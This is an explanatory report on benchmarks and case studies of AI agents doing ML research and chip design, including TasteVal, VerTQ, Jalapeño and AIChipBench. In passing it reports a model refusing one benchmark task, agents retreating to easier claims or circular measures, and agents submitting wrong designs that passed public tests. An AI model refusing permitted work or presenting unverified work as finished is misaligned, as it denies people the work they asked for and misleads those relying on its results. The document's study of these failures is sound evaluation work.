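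If an AI reviewer can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts in reinforcement learning to train AI systems to do better research. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

### TasteVal: how much computing an agent needs

The *TasteVal* benchmark (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests two parts of research judgement, or "research taste": designing experiments and interpreting the results. A person chooses the problem.

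The work is split between two agents to separate taste from coding skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results without interpreting them. The Researcher then decides what to try next. It has 40 hours of GPU time to use within 120 hours of real time, and it must use all 40 unless the 120 hours run out first.

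The eight tasks are secret, to keep the answers out of training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool is full of spam and menus, and it contains a hundred times more Chinese than Zulu, but all nine languages count equally in the final score. The Researcher sees one score while it works, and a hidden test determines the final one.

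For comparison, 24 human experts did the same tasks with the same Coder and limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts did each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. An expert and a model rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores:

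compute multiplier = (GPU hours the expert needs to reach that score) / (GPU hours the model needs to reach it)

The run with the lower final score counts as having used its full 40 hours. If the expert finishes lower and the model passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes lower and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The researchers take the geometric mean of these ratios over six runs per task and then over tasks, so that a 2 and a 0.5 cancel out.

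This comparison works badly when one side is much stronger, because the result then depends on how soon the stronger side reached a middling score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference model of about the same age (Claude Opus 5.0 for the newest models) and convert the result into expert units. The conversion adds uncertainty, since the ratio between two reference models can vary up to ninefold across tasks.

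Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It needed less than half as much GPU time as the best expert to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but the result hardly changes if everyone is scored on the other seven.

The final scores are closer together. Opus 5.5's improvement over a simple starting solution was only 1.14 times the best expert's. New models reach a good result much sooner than old ones, but the final result improves more slowly. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the measure based on final scores has doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

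The transcripts also show that the experts were still ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in some ways. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random starting point. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom stopped testing a bad idea partway through.

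Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions by novelty. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts, and none contained an invented component. This is limited evidence that models can't invent components, because the human experts didn't invent any either. They combined known parts in 72% of their submissions and modified a part in 8%. Combining known methods may simply be the sensible approach with forty hours on one GPU.

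A further experiment removed the visible score from four tasks. The Researcher was told only that a hidden score existed, and had to build its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also never tried this harder version, so the true gap between models and people might be smaller. Still, the results suggest that much of the models' efficiency depends on being able to see a score.

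### Predicting which experiments will work

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make such predictions. They had models propose 288 changes to working solutions for eight past data-science competitions, and ran every change. They then showed five leading models each change with its code and asked them to predict the new score.

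The best predictor, Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, so the real outcomes accounted for about half of the variation in its predictions. The researchers use a simple statistical model in which the idea a predictor ranks highest achieves, on average, √R² of the truly best idea's gain over the average idea. For Opus 5.5 that is √0.49, or 70%, compared with 100% for a perfect predictor and 0% for random choice.

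Opus 5.5 also got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. This may slightly overstate its ability, because the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. A real shortlist contains only ideas that researchers hope will help, and telling those apart is probably harder. All five models underestimated large effects. For a real improvement of 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 would typically predict about 1.2. This is a weakness when choosing experiments, because researchers most want to find the rare large gains. Accuracy also varied widely by task, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying abusive comments and 0.39 for recognising dog breeds.

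TasteVal included a similar test on 1,173 experiments from its own runs. The models could see the results of earlier experiments in each run. They have closed about half of the gap in accuracy between simply guessing that the score will stay the same and the best that random variation allows.

Deciding which question deserves an experiment is harder than predicting the score of a given idea. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had agents make this decision. Six models read recent papers on language processing, then proposed and ranked five small experiments for each paper. A separate agent attempted all 415. AI judges found 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Of the completed experiments, 5% opened a new direction.

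The rankings were less impressive. The agents' first choice was also the judges' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing whichever experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. The agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them highest. All the judges were AI models, and no people did the same exercise, so it isn't clear whether a human researcher would rank the experiments any better.

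### Choosing the next step, with hindsight

Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those its own researchers had made in real work. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher used Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and selected 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It gave each model the session up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

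Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The company chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so many reasonable alternatives would have looked better. The win rates are therefore not evidence that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

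The selection matters because a model that wins 64% of the comparisons at weak moments and 20% at strong ones would win half of them overall only if about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were weak. That seems unlikely for experienced staff. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict how they would have turned out.

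### Do TasteVal and the shadow evaluations contradict each other?

The best model beat the best experts in TasteVal, but experts rejected everything the agents produced in the shadow evaluations. Several differences between the two studies might explain the contrasting results.

| | TasteVal | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 20, of which Opus 5.5 did best (2.30). Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.59 | Opus 4.8, with a check on GPT-5.6 Sol |
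| Time | 40 GPU hours within 120 hours by the clock | Six days |
| Human comparison | Experts with the same limits | Authors who had worked on the question for months |
| Who framed the question | The benchmark's designers, including the scoring rule | The original authors, who left open how to answer it |
| What the judges graded | One submission's score on hidden data | A whole paper, including its argument and writing |

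Part of the difference comes from which models were tested. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, which earned the multiplier of 2.30, and both models they did test fall below the experts on TasteVal. But Opus 4.8 was not far below, and its final scores there matched the best experts' on average. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, it still wrote papers that experts rejected outright.

Time doesn't explain much either. Both tests allowed days of work, and the two main shadow runs ended with most of their budget unspent. The human standard matters, because satisfying someone who has spent months on a question is harder than matching someone who has spent a week. But the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, and a week is long enough to get those right.

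How the question is framed seems to matter most. In TasteVal, the designers had already decided what success meant, and the Researcher learned after each scored experiment whether it was getting closer. It could not choose a circular measure, retreat to an easier claim or stop early, so several of the failures in the shadow evaluations were impossible. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the visible score, the multiplier roughly halved. Agents in both studies were poor at judging how much evidence a result needs.

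The two results are compatible because agents can be very efficient at choosing experiments when a score shows how each one turned out, and still choose badly when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. AI R&D contains both kinds of work, and nobody has measured the proportions well. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with stronger models and more papers. If the original authors then accept some of the papers, the 2026 failures happened mostly because the models were too weak. If a model that is twice as efficient as an expert on TasteVal still has its papers rejected, forecasts that treat experimental efficiency as a measure of general research judgement will be too optimistic.

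## Demonstrations of AI in chip design

Chip designers have many of the automatic checks that open-ended research lacks. Simulators and layout software let an agent work toward a measurable score for much of the job, as it does in autoresearch. Several companies have described AI doing this on tasks ranging from arranging blocks on a chip to building a small accelerator from a page of instructions. Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, which rarely mention failed attempts, so readers can't calculate pass rates from them as they could from repeated trials.

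### Google's layouts and circuits

The best-known early case is a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that handles one step of physical design. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described it in a 2021 Nature paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. AlphaChip took a circuit that engineers had already written and placed its large blocks, mostly memories, on the silicon one at a time. At the end it received a score based on estimated wire length, routing congestion and component density. It learned from these scores through reinforcement learning, and could use what it had learned from one chip on the next. Google's team reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of the company's engineers. Google used the method on its own accelerators, tensor processing units (TPUs).

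Other researchers disputed the comparison. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older search technique, generally matched or beat it. Igor Markov, who works for the design-software company Synopsys, argued that the paper had left out data and code needed to reproduce it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had skipped the training on earlier chips and used far too little computing power. Nature re-examined the paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

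Google says it has used AlphaChip in three generations of TPU, including for 25 blocks of the Trillium chip. Google had the chips made, which is good evidence that the layouts were usable. It doesn't show whether AlphaChip beats the best commercial tools, since outsiders can't run both on Google's designs.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had changed the RTL itself. AlphaEvolve has Gemini models propose many edits to a program, scores each one and builds on the best. It found and removed some unnecessary bits in a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit from a TPU. The new version passed verification, and Google put it into an upcoming TPU. But DeepMind added that synthesis software had independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. The system did more for the training software,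 where it made one matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster and so cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to automate chip design so that better chips and better AI models can speed up each other's development. In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation. The company had not yet presented a chip of its own, so investors were relying on its plan and the founders' record with AlphaChip.

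### From a research paper to VerTQ

In Google's cases, people had already decided what the chip would do and how. The start-up Verkor left more of these decisions to its agents. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a multi-agent harness that used models released in April 2026 to design an accelerator called VerTQ in about 80 hours.

VerTQ is for inference, or running a trained model to answer requests. As a language model writes, it stores numbers about every earlier token in a KV cache and reads them all to produce each new one. The cache can fill much of an accelerator's memory when the text is long. In March 2026 Google publicised TurboQuant, a method for compressing the cache. VerTQ implements this method in hardware. It sits between the processor and the memory, shrinks the cache by a factor of 4.3, and calculates attention (which earlier tokens matter for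 the next one) without decompressing the data.

Verkor's engineers supplied a brief of about a page, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software implementation. They chose the algorithm, the number formats, a clock rate of 125 MHz and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, for testing. They also suggested where the block should sit and which calculations it should handle. The design was for a particular field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The engineers asked the agents to leave out all error handling, which makes the job much easier than designing a commercial chip.

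The agents then worked out the architecture and wrote their own specification. They wrote and tested the RTL, connected the design to vLLM (a common program for serving language models), and ran it through synthesis, placement and routing. The FPGA consists of four pieces of silicon with slow connections between them, so the agents fitted the design onto three and minimized the crossings between them. The design met the 125 MHz target.

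The version of VerTQ with eight parallel attention pipelines has 5,129 floating-point arithmetic units. Krishna and colleagues estimate that it would take up 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process from the chip manufacturer TSMC. They give exact component counts for a one-pipeline version but only rounded counts for the eight-pipeline version, which suggests that the larger design is partly an extrapolation. No foundry has made either version.

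#### How the agents checked it

The agents checked each module cycle by cycle against a Python reference program. They then simulated the whole system with data captured from Qwen3-4B. Verkor had few simulation servers, so the only test that covered all 36 layers of the model used a context of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

The short test is a serious limitation for this chip because compressing the cache matters most when the context is long. Krishna and colleagues mention that they would like to test 32,000 tokens, which is 500 times longer. Small numerical errors can build up as the chip adds contributions from more tokens, and a bug might appear only when an address or a counter grows large. The short test makes a gross design error unlikely, but it provides little evidence of how VerTQ would perform at the long contexts where somebody would want to use it.

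Much of the debugging concerned small numerical differences between VerTQ's outputs and those of the reference program. These arose because the agents saved hardware by using 16-bit arithmetic where they could and 32-bit arithmetic only where they had to. A difference could be harmless rounding or a sign of a bug, so the agents had to trace each one to its cause. Most came from reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and hardware use. One came from a mistake in a fast circuit the agents had built to approximate exponentials, which attention uses to weight the earlier tokens. The approximation was too inaccurate in some situations, so they replaced it with a more precise polynomial.

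This is encouraging, because a designer has to find such mistakes before tape-out. But to recognize a wrong number, the agents relied on a reference program that somebody had already written to compute the right one. An agent inventing both a new algorithm and the hardware for it would first have to establish that the algorithm was correct.

#### How much the people decided

In December 2025, the earlier version of Design Conductor built a simple processor for RISC-V, an open instruction set, in about 12 hours. The processor could run Linux, and the agents checked it against Spike, an established RISC-V simulator. But this version of Design Conductor needed a very precise specification and was weak at architecture and timing. Krishna and colleagues compare it to a highly skilled, tireless implementer rather than a true designer. Some people in the industry pointed out that the models had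 probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in their training data. The team calls this objection specious, but it seems reasonable given how many public designs exist.

VerTQ largely avoids that objection. Krishna and colleagues know of no other TurboQuant hardware, so the agents had no finished hardware design to copy, although they did have the software. The project spent 12 times as much on tokens as the RISC-V processor project and took nearly seven times as long.

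The paper also covers three smaller designs, and their briefs show that "autonomous" work can still involve a good deal of human direction. One is an AES encryption circuit with versions for an FPGA and a 7-nanometre process. An engineer explained in the brief that the FPGA structure would be too slow at 7 nanometres and that the agents would need to divide one component into many short stages, yet the paper presents it as interesting that Design Conductor chose a different structure for each version. For a network switch that adds up numbers from several accelerators during training, the engineers specified in detail the packet format, the number of adders and the order of operations. The third design, a 32-bit adder, is better evidence of skill because the agents were given little more than a target of 800 MHz. They tested it on 918,000 inputs and reached 896 MHz, a higher clock rate than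 a commercial equivalent.

Krishna and colleagues report that the agents sometimes rewrote RTL when a small change to a layout script would have solved the problem, and sometimes set themselves overly ambitious clock targets. They could spend 20 minutes rechecking the code to answer a simple question, such as how many floating-point units a design had. Human review is the team's main bottleneck, and the only remedy the team has found is for people to think through the key constraints before the agents start. Verkor picked these four designs from a larger number of tests, so the paper doesn't show how often a brief like VerTQ's leads to a working design.

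### What AI did on Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño, also an inference chip, is much larger than VerTQ and physically exists, but people led the project and AI did only parts of it. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, from Tom's Hardware, estimates the area of its main piece of silicon at about 840 square millimetres. That is nearly 150 times the estimated area of VerTQ and close to the largest area that a foundry's machines can print at once.

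OpenAI did the core design of its Jalapeño chip, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The chip company Broadcom turned that design into a manufacturable layout and supplied the networking technology, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

The clearest examples of AI's contribution are arithmetic circuits. On *The OpenAI Podcast*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described having a model look for further savings in components that people had already optimised. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying that the company's experts recognised the ideas and would say, "Yeah, this was on my list", but that the list had about 20 items that would have taken them another month. Brockman didn't think the model had found anything that human designers couldn't have.

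OpenAI gave figures for AI-assisted chip design in August at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a 56% improvement in PPA (power, performance and area) over a human baseline for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, and a matrix unit 10% smaller. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds that AI help made the vector units 8% smaller. The 56% is hard to interpret without separate figures for power, performance and area. It also applies to one small circuit, and the gain is smaller for larger parts of the chip, since a matrix unit also contains adders, storage and wiring. If the matrix units took up a third of the chip, for example, making them 10% smaller would free about 3% of its area. This saving is useful on a chip already near the maximum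 size, but people still designed the overall architecture.

Agents also did much of the repetitive checking. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, as saying that his team starts "hundreds of them" to work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the logs, work out what went wrong, adjust the design tools' settings and try again. This probably helps explain another claim in the Hot Chips talk, that OpenAI made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Designers usually avoid late changes because each one means repeating a lot of verification. If agents can repeat it overnight, designers can keep improving the chip for longer.

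#### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. Shan and colleagues put the start of design work in mid-2024 and the tape-out in November 2025, about 16 months later. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI, in its Hot Chips presentation, counted the nine months from the first RTL and dated the architectural concept to late 2024.

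The choice matters when comparing Jalapeño with other projects. According to Tom's Hardware, designing such a chip from scratch usually takes 18 to 24 months. Nine months would be half that time or less, while 16 months is only slightly below the low end of the range. The 16-month figure is the fairer comparison, since "from scratch" presumably includes the architecture. It is still very fast for a team that was hiring its first engineers at the start.

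Shan and colleagues say the schedule confirms that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses its own logic across customers' chips, and Futurum Group notes that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging. Nobody built the same chip without AI, so there is no way to tell precisely how much each factor shortened the schedule. Brockman's account suggests that the circuit optimisations saved about a month. The overnight verification may have saved more, but OpenAI has not published an estimate.

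#### Writing the chip's software

AI had more freedom in writing Jalapeño's kernels. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's team used Codex to get three open-weight models, which anyone can download, running at high performance within two months. The original plan for the chip had not included these models. For selected parts of one model, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts, though the speed-up for the whole model would be smaller.

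Early on, people worked closely with the agents on these kernels. Later, according to Shan and colleagues, Codex wrote the attention kernels for the DeepSeek R1 model without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. The kernels had to pass correctness checks, and answers computed on Jalapeño to a set of school mathematics problems were about as accurate as those computed on Nvidia chips. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5%, so engineers can test ideas before running them on hardware.

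OpenAI designed parts of the accelerator's architecture so that AI could write the kernels. Programmers control where data sits and when it moves, which is tedious for people but gives an agent a predictable target to optimise. According to the survey by Shen and colleagues, nobody had yet examined this link from accelerator to kernel.

#### Whether the chip is better

In OpenAI's tests on three models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but relied on the company's numbers. They think Nvidia's newer Rubin is the right comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. They estimate that Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt than Rubin and roughly as many per dollar. The tests used single requests of fixed length, which are easier to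 optimise for than an agent's long, many-step sessions.

Jalapeño appears to be a very good chip, and AI improved some of its circuits. But its gains over Nvidia's chips come mainly from its architecture, which OpenAI doesn't attribute to AI.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is not meant for training new models (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026), so OpenAI will still depend on Nvidia and others for that. An inference chip can help indirectly, because research agents run on inference, and so does the part of reinforcement learning in which a model produces its attempts. Cheaper inference would let the same budget pay for more of both.

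### From tape-out to the data centre

Jalapeño's schedule shows how much remains to be done once a design is finished.

| Date | Stage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architectural concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL, counting back nine months from tape-out | ServeTheHome |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
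| June 2026 | Samples run AI models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | First benchmark results, with a revised version already at the foundry | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | OpenAI |
| 2027 | Production increases gradually, with most chips arriving late in the year | Shan and colleagues |

Deployment was planned to start about 13 months after tape-out. If agents had written and verified the RTL instantly, the time from first RTL to deployment would have fallen from about 22 months to 13, a speed-up of 1.7 times. Any further speed-up would require shortening the period after tape-out.

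The foundry begins by making the masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for TSMC's 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million, and that a whole chip project costs over $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. Their company, Verkor, sells an alternative to this way of designing chips, so it has a reason to quote high figures. If the figures are roughly right, masks account for less than a tenth of the cost, and agents could make chip projects much cheaper even if they did little to shorten the wait for the foundry.

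The wafers then spend months in the foundry. Jalapeño took somewhere between two and six months to go from tape-out to working samples. According to OpenAI's timeline, Codex was running on the chip in early 2026, whereas Shan and colleagues count only three months of work on the physical chip by late August.

The next step is packaging, in which workers and machines mount the processor beside its stacks of memory on a shared base, using a TSMC technique called CoWoS. Futurum Group calls the supply of this packaging the industry's chokepoint, because Google, Meta and others compete for the same production lines. A better design tool would not give OpenAI a larger share of those lines.

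When the samples arrive, engineers power them up, look for faults and compare their behaviour with the simulations. This stage, called bring-up, often leads to a revised chip. OpenAI's revised version should do about 25% more work per watt than the first and makes it easier to record what happens inside the chip, but it had to go through the foundry again. OpenAI's June announcement described nine months "from design to production", but in August the company was still carrying out production qualification, the tests that show whether a chip is reliable enough to manufacture and use in large numbers.

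Deployment needs racks, switches, cooling and electricity. One Jalapeño system has a rack of 128 chips and a second rack of ordinary processors that control them. The two racks together draw about 160 kilowatts. OpenAI is collecting reliability data with data-centre operators until January, and is also trying to shorten the time between a rack's arrival and its first use. Now that the software works, Shan and colleagues expect most of the remaining difficulties to be in manufacturing and operating the hardware.

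A company can partly offset this delay by developing several generations of chips at once. OpenAI has a second version of Jalapeño far along in development and a third at an earlier stage, so new chips could arrive more often than every two or three years. But designers have to start each chip before they know how the previous one performs in use. Faster design tools let them start later, with more recent information about the models the chip will run.

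### Robots in factories

People do less of the material handling in chip factories than in most other factories. In a modern foundry, vehicles on overhead tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, and software schedules their routes. People mostly install, maintain and repair the machines, and trace the cause when too many chips are faulty. That work varies from day to day, and a mistake can ruin expensive equipment.

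General-purpose robots have started with simpler jobs than repairing lithography machines. In 2025 the robotics company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The robots worked on a real production line, but they repeated one task with a few known parts. Repairing a lithography machine involves thousands of different parts, and faults that nobody has seen before. Assembling and replacing data-centre racks is somewhere between the two in difficulty, and is probably a more realistic early use for such robots.

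## Controlled tests of AI accelerator design

VerTQ and Jalapeño were single projects, so they can't show how often agents succeed at chip design. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four agents, which made 9,136 attempts to build or speed up a small accelerator. Each accelerator had to run a particular language model, such as Llama 3.2 3B, and get every number exactly right.

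### One right answer for every number

A chip that runs a language model handles one token at a time. It reads the token, computes a score for every token that could come next, and updates its state, which is the set of numbers it keeps for later steps, such as the KV cache.

Most language models run on floating-point numbers. Two correct designs can then give slightly different results, because they round at different points, and Verkor's agents had to work out whether each such difference mattered. Wang's team avoided this problem by converting each model to whole-number arithmetic and fixing every detail, including the order of additions, the rounding rule and what happens when a result is too large to store. One step of the model is then

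(zₜ, sₜ₊₁) = F(xₜ, pₜ, sₜ; W)

Here x is the token at step t, p is its position in the text, s is the state before the step, W is the model's weights and z is the set of scores. A reference program computes F, and any difference between its results and those of the agent's circuit is a bug. Agents can query the program but can't read its code. They choose how many clock cycles a step takes.

In some tasks the agent adapts a working accelerator to a different model. In others it gets only the module declarations, some arithmetic components and supporting files, and has to write the rest. An attempt on the Qwen3.5-0.8B model is limited to 12 hours and 420 tool calls. One full pass of checks and synthesis takes 162 minutes, so the agent has time for at most four full passes.

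The agent debugs its design against public tests. When it submits, the evaluator freezes the RTL and grades it in a separate, clean copy of the project. The design must pass the public tests again, then a hidden set whose results the agent never sees. The hidden tests use new weights, new text, resets during use and a memory that sometimes responds late. The design must also go through synthesis, leave protected files unchanged and, in most tasks, pass safety checks on its controller. The evaluator rejects the design if it fails any of these requirements.

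### A fault that the output hides

Wang and colleagues built a tiny example, with a vocabulary of four tokens and one deliberate fault, to show why they check the state as well as the output.

Modules in a circuit pass data to each other through a handshake. The sender signals that its data is valid, the receiver signals that it is ready, and the transfer happens only in a clock cycle when both signals are on. The faulty circuit saves an entry in its cache whenever the data is valid, without waiting for the receiver. If the receiver is busy for a few cycles, the circuit saves the same entry several times.

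| Transaction (completed step) | Stored state | Scores | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong: the cache counts 4 entries instead of 2 | Right | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong: 12, 12, −6, −5 instead of 13, 12, −6, −6 | Right |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

At transaction 5, the fault has lowered the top score from 13 to 12, which creates a tie, but the circuit still chooses the right token. A test that compared only the chosen tokens and stopped after five transactions would therefore pass this design.

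The correct repair is a single line that saves the entry only when the data is valid and the receiver is ready. A partial repair is more dangerous. Wang's team wrote one that protected the cache entries but still let the count run ahead. With that repair, every output in the public tests was correct, but the design failed four of the five hidden cases.

### Showing the agent where the state goes wrong

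If a wrong score appears at transaction 5, an agent has to trace it back to a mistake made three transactions earlier. Wang and colleagues measured how much it helps to show the agent where that mistake is. On three tasks, they gave agents one of three kinds of feedback: only the wrong outputs, a warning that the state was wrong somewhere, or the location of the first wrong value and the correct number.

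Agents produced an acceptable design in 144 of 384 attempts when they saw only outputs, in 208 with the warning, and in 295 with the location. The location helped all four agents on all three tasks, raising acceptance by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points compared with outputs alone. It also cut the agent time per accepted design from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

Among attempts with a fault in the state, agents found the fault nearly as often with the warning (84%) as with the location (91%). But they repaired it in 51% of those attempts with the warning, compared with 74% with the location.

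This helps automation, since a program can supply such feedback without a person. But as with VerTQ, someone first has to write the reference program. It should be easier to write than the RTL because it is ordinary software, but a mistake in it would let an incorrect chip design pass the tests.

### How often agents succeed

The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in the same harness, at each developer's default reasoning effort. Their success depended heavily on what they were given at the start.

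| Task | Attempts accepted, by task |
|---|---|
| Build an accelerator for a four-layer test model from interfaces | 71–81% |
| Adapt a working accelerator to a full-size model | 48–79% |
| Build an accelerator for a full-size model from interfaces | 26–40% |

The largest of the "full-size" models have only around four billion parameters. To build an accelerator for one of them, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, from interfaces, a typical successful agent added about 34,000 lines of RTL within a 30-hour limit. Including failed attempts, an accepted full-size design built from interfaces took between 46 and 184 hours of agent time, depending on the task and the agent. No engineers attempted the tasks under the same limits, so the benchmark can't show whether the agents did better or worse than people would.

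Agents also succeeded less often when their designs had to stay exact over more steps. In an experiment with the four-layer model, their success rate fell from 88% on one-step tests to 40% on sixteen-step tests. A 50% larger budget raised the sixteen-step rate to 59%, so some of the failures reflect the limits on time and tokens more than the agents' ability. In the main set of tasks, about a quarter of attempts ended because the agent ran out of time, tokens or tool calls.

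Results also depend partly on luck. When agents made three attempts at the same problem, the outcomes differed in 26 of 64 cases. A company could run many attempts and keep a good one, provided it could tell which was good.

### Accepted designs that later failed

Good designs were difficult to identify. In the main tasks, 148 designs passed every public test but failed the final evaluation. Wang and colleagues then took 69 designs that had also passed the final evaluation and tested them on new text under four conditions. Of these, 45 failed at least once within 32 steps, the length covered by their original tests.

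Each design ran 32 sequences, and 96% of all sequences were exact. Nine of the 85 failures came from new text alone. The others occurred when the memory responded late, when the circuit was reset after use, or when a sequence started with the cache partly filled. In 17 of the 85, the outputs were right and only the state was wrong.

A fault in 4% of unusual cases might be tolerable in software until the next update. A manufactured chip is much harder to correct, and it runs for years under conditions that no test set covers completely. On this evidence, passing tests doesn't justify enough confidence in an agent's work for tape-out, even though these tests were far more thorough than a simple comparison of outputs.

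The standard can be met. Three reference designs, which engineers had written by hand or assembled from parts drafted by an agent, stayed exact in the same retest. For another model, the reference design began as an AI submission that had passed every check, but an engineer still changed 70 of its lines. The changes were mostly in how it handled resets, which was also one of the most common sources of failure in the retest.

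Better tests can catch many of the faults that public tests miss. When Wang's team planted 48 known faults in working designs, the public tests caught three and the complete evaluator caught 43, without rejecting any correct designs. The evaluator still missed five. The team could count those misses because it had planted the faults, but nobody knows how many faults remain in a new design.

### Making a correct design faster

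A second set of tasks is closer to improving a chip. Each agent starts with a correct accelerator and tries to make it faster. An attempt counts as an improvement if

R/R₀ ≥ 1.05 and L/L₀ ≤ 1.02

and the design still passes every correctness check. R is the number of tokens per second, L is the number of lookup tables (the small blocks from which an FPGA builds its logic), and the zeros mark the starting design. The Qwen3.5-0.8B accelerator starts at 4.0 tokens per second with 61,800 lookup tables, so an improved version needs at least 4.2 tokens per second and may use about 63,000.

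Without the 2% limit on area, an agent could get more speed by duplicating parts of the circuit, which would show little design skill. The limit doesn't cover all of the area, though, because it leaves out the FPGA's separate blocks for multiplication and memory.

Of 1,536 attempts, 569 (37%) met the rule. Another 396 ended with a correct design that was not improved enough, and 571 ended with no correct design, although every one of them had started with one. In one failed attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol used all 420 tool calls and finished with an accelerator that was incorrect and slower than the original.

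Some of this damage would be easy to avoid. In 377 of the 571 cases, the agent reached a limit while its design was broken. If the harness had kept the last correct version, as autoresearch does, only time would have been lost. The other 194 cases are more worrying because the agent itself submitted a wrong design.

When the agents succeeded, their median gain in speed was between 12% and 17%, depending on the agent, compared with 11% to 12% for the benchmark's own optimised versions of two designs. After placement and routing, which the agents did not do themselves, 495 of the 569 improvements still met the rule at the clock speed actually reached.

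Wang and colleagues combine the two sets of tasks by multiplying the average success rates:

score = 100 × (share of designs accepted) × (share of designs improved)

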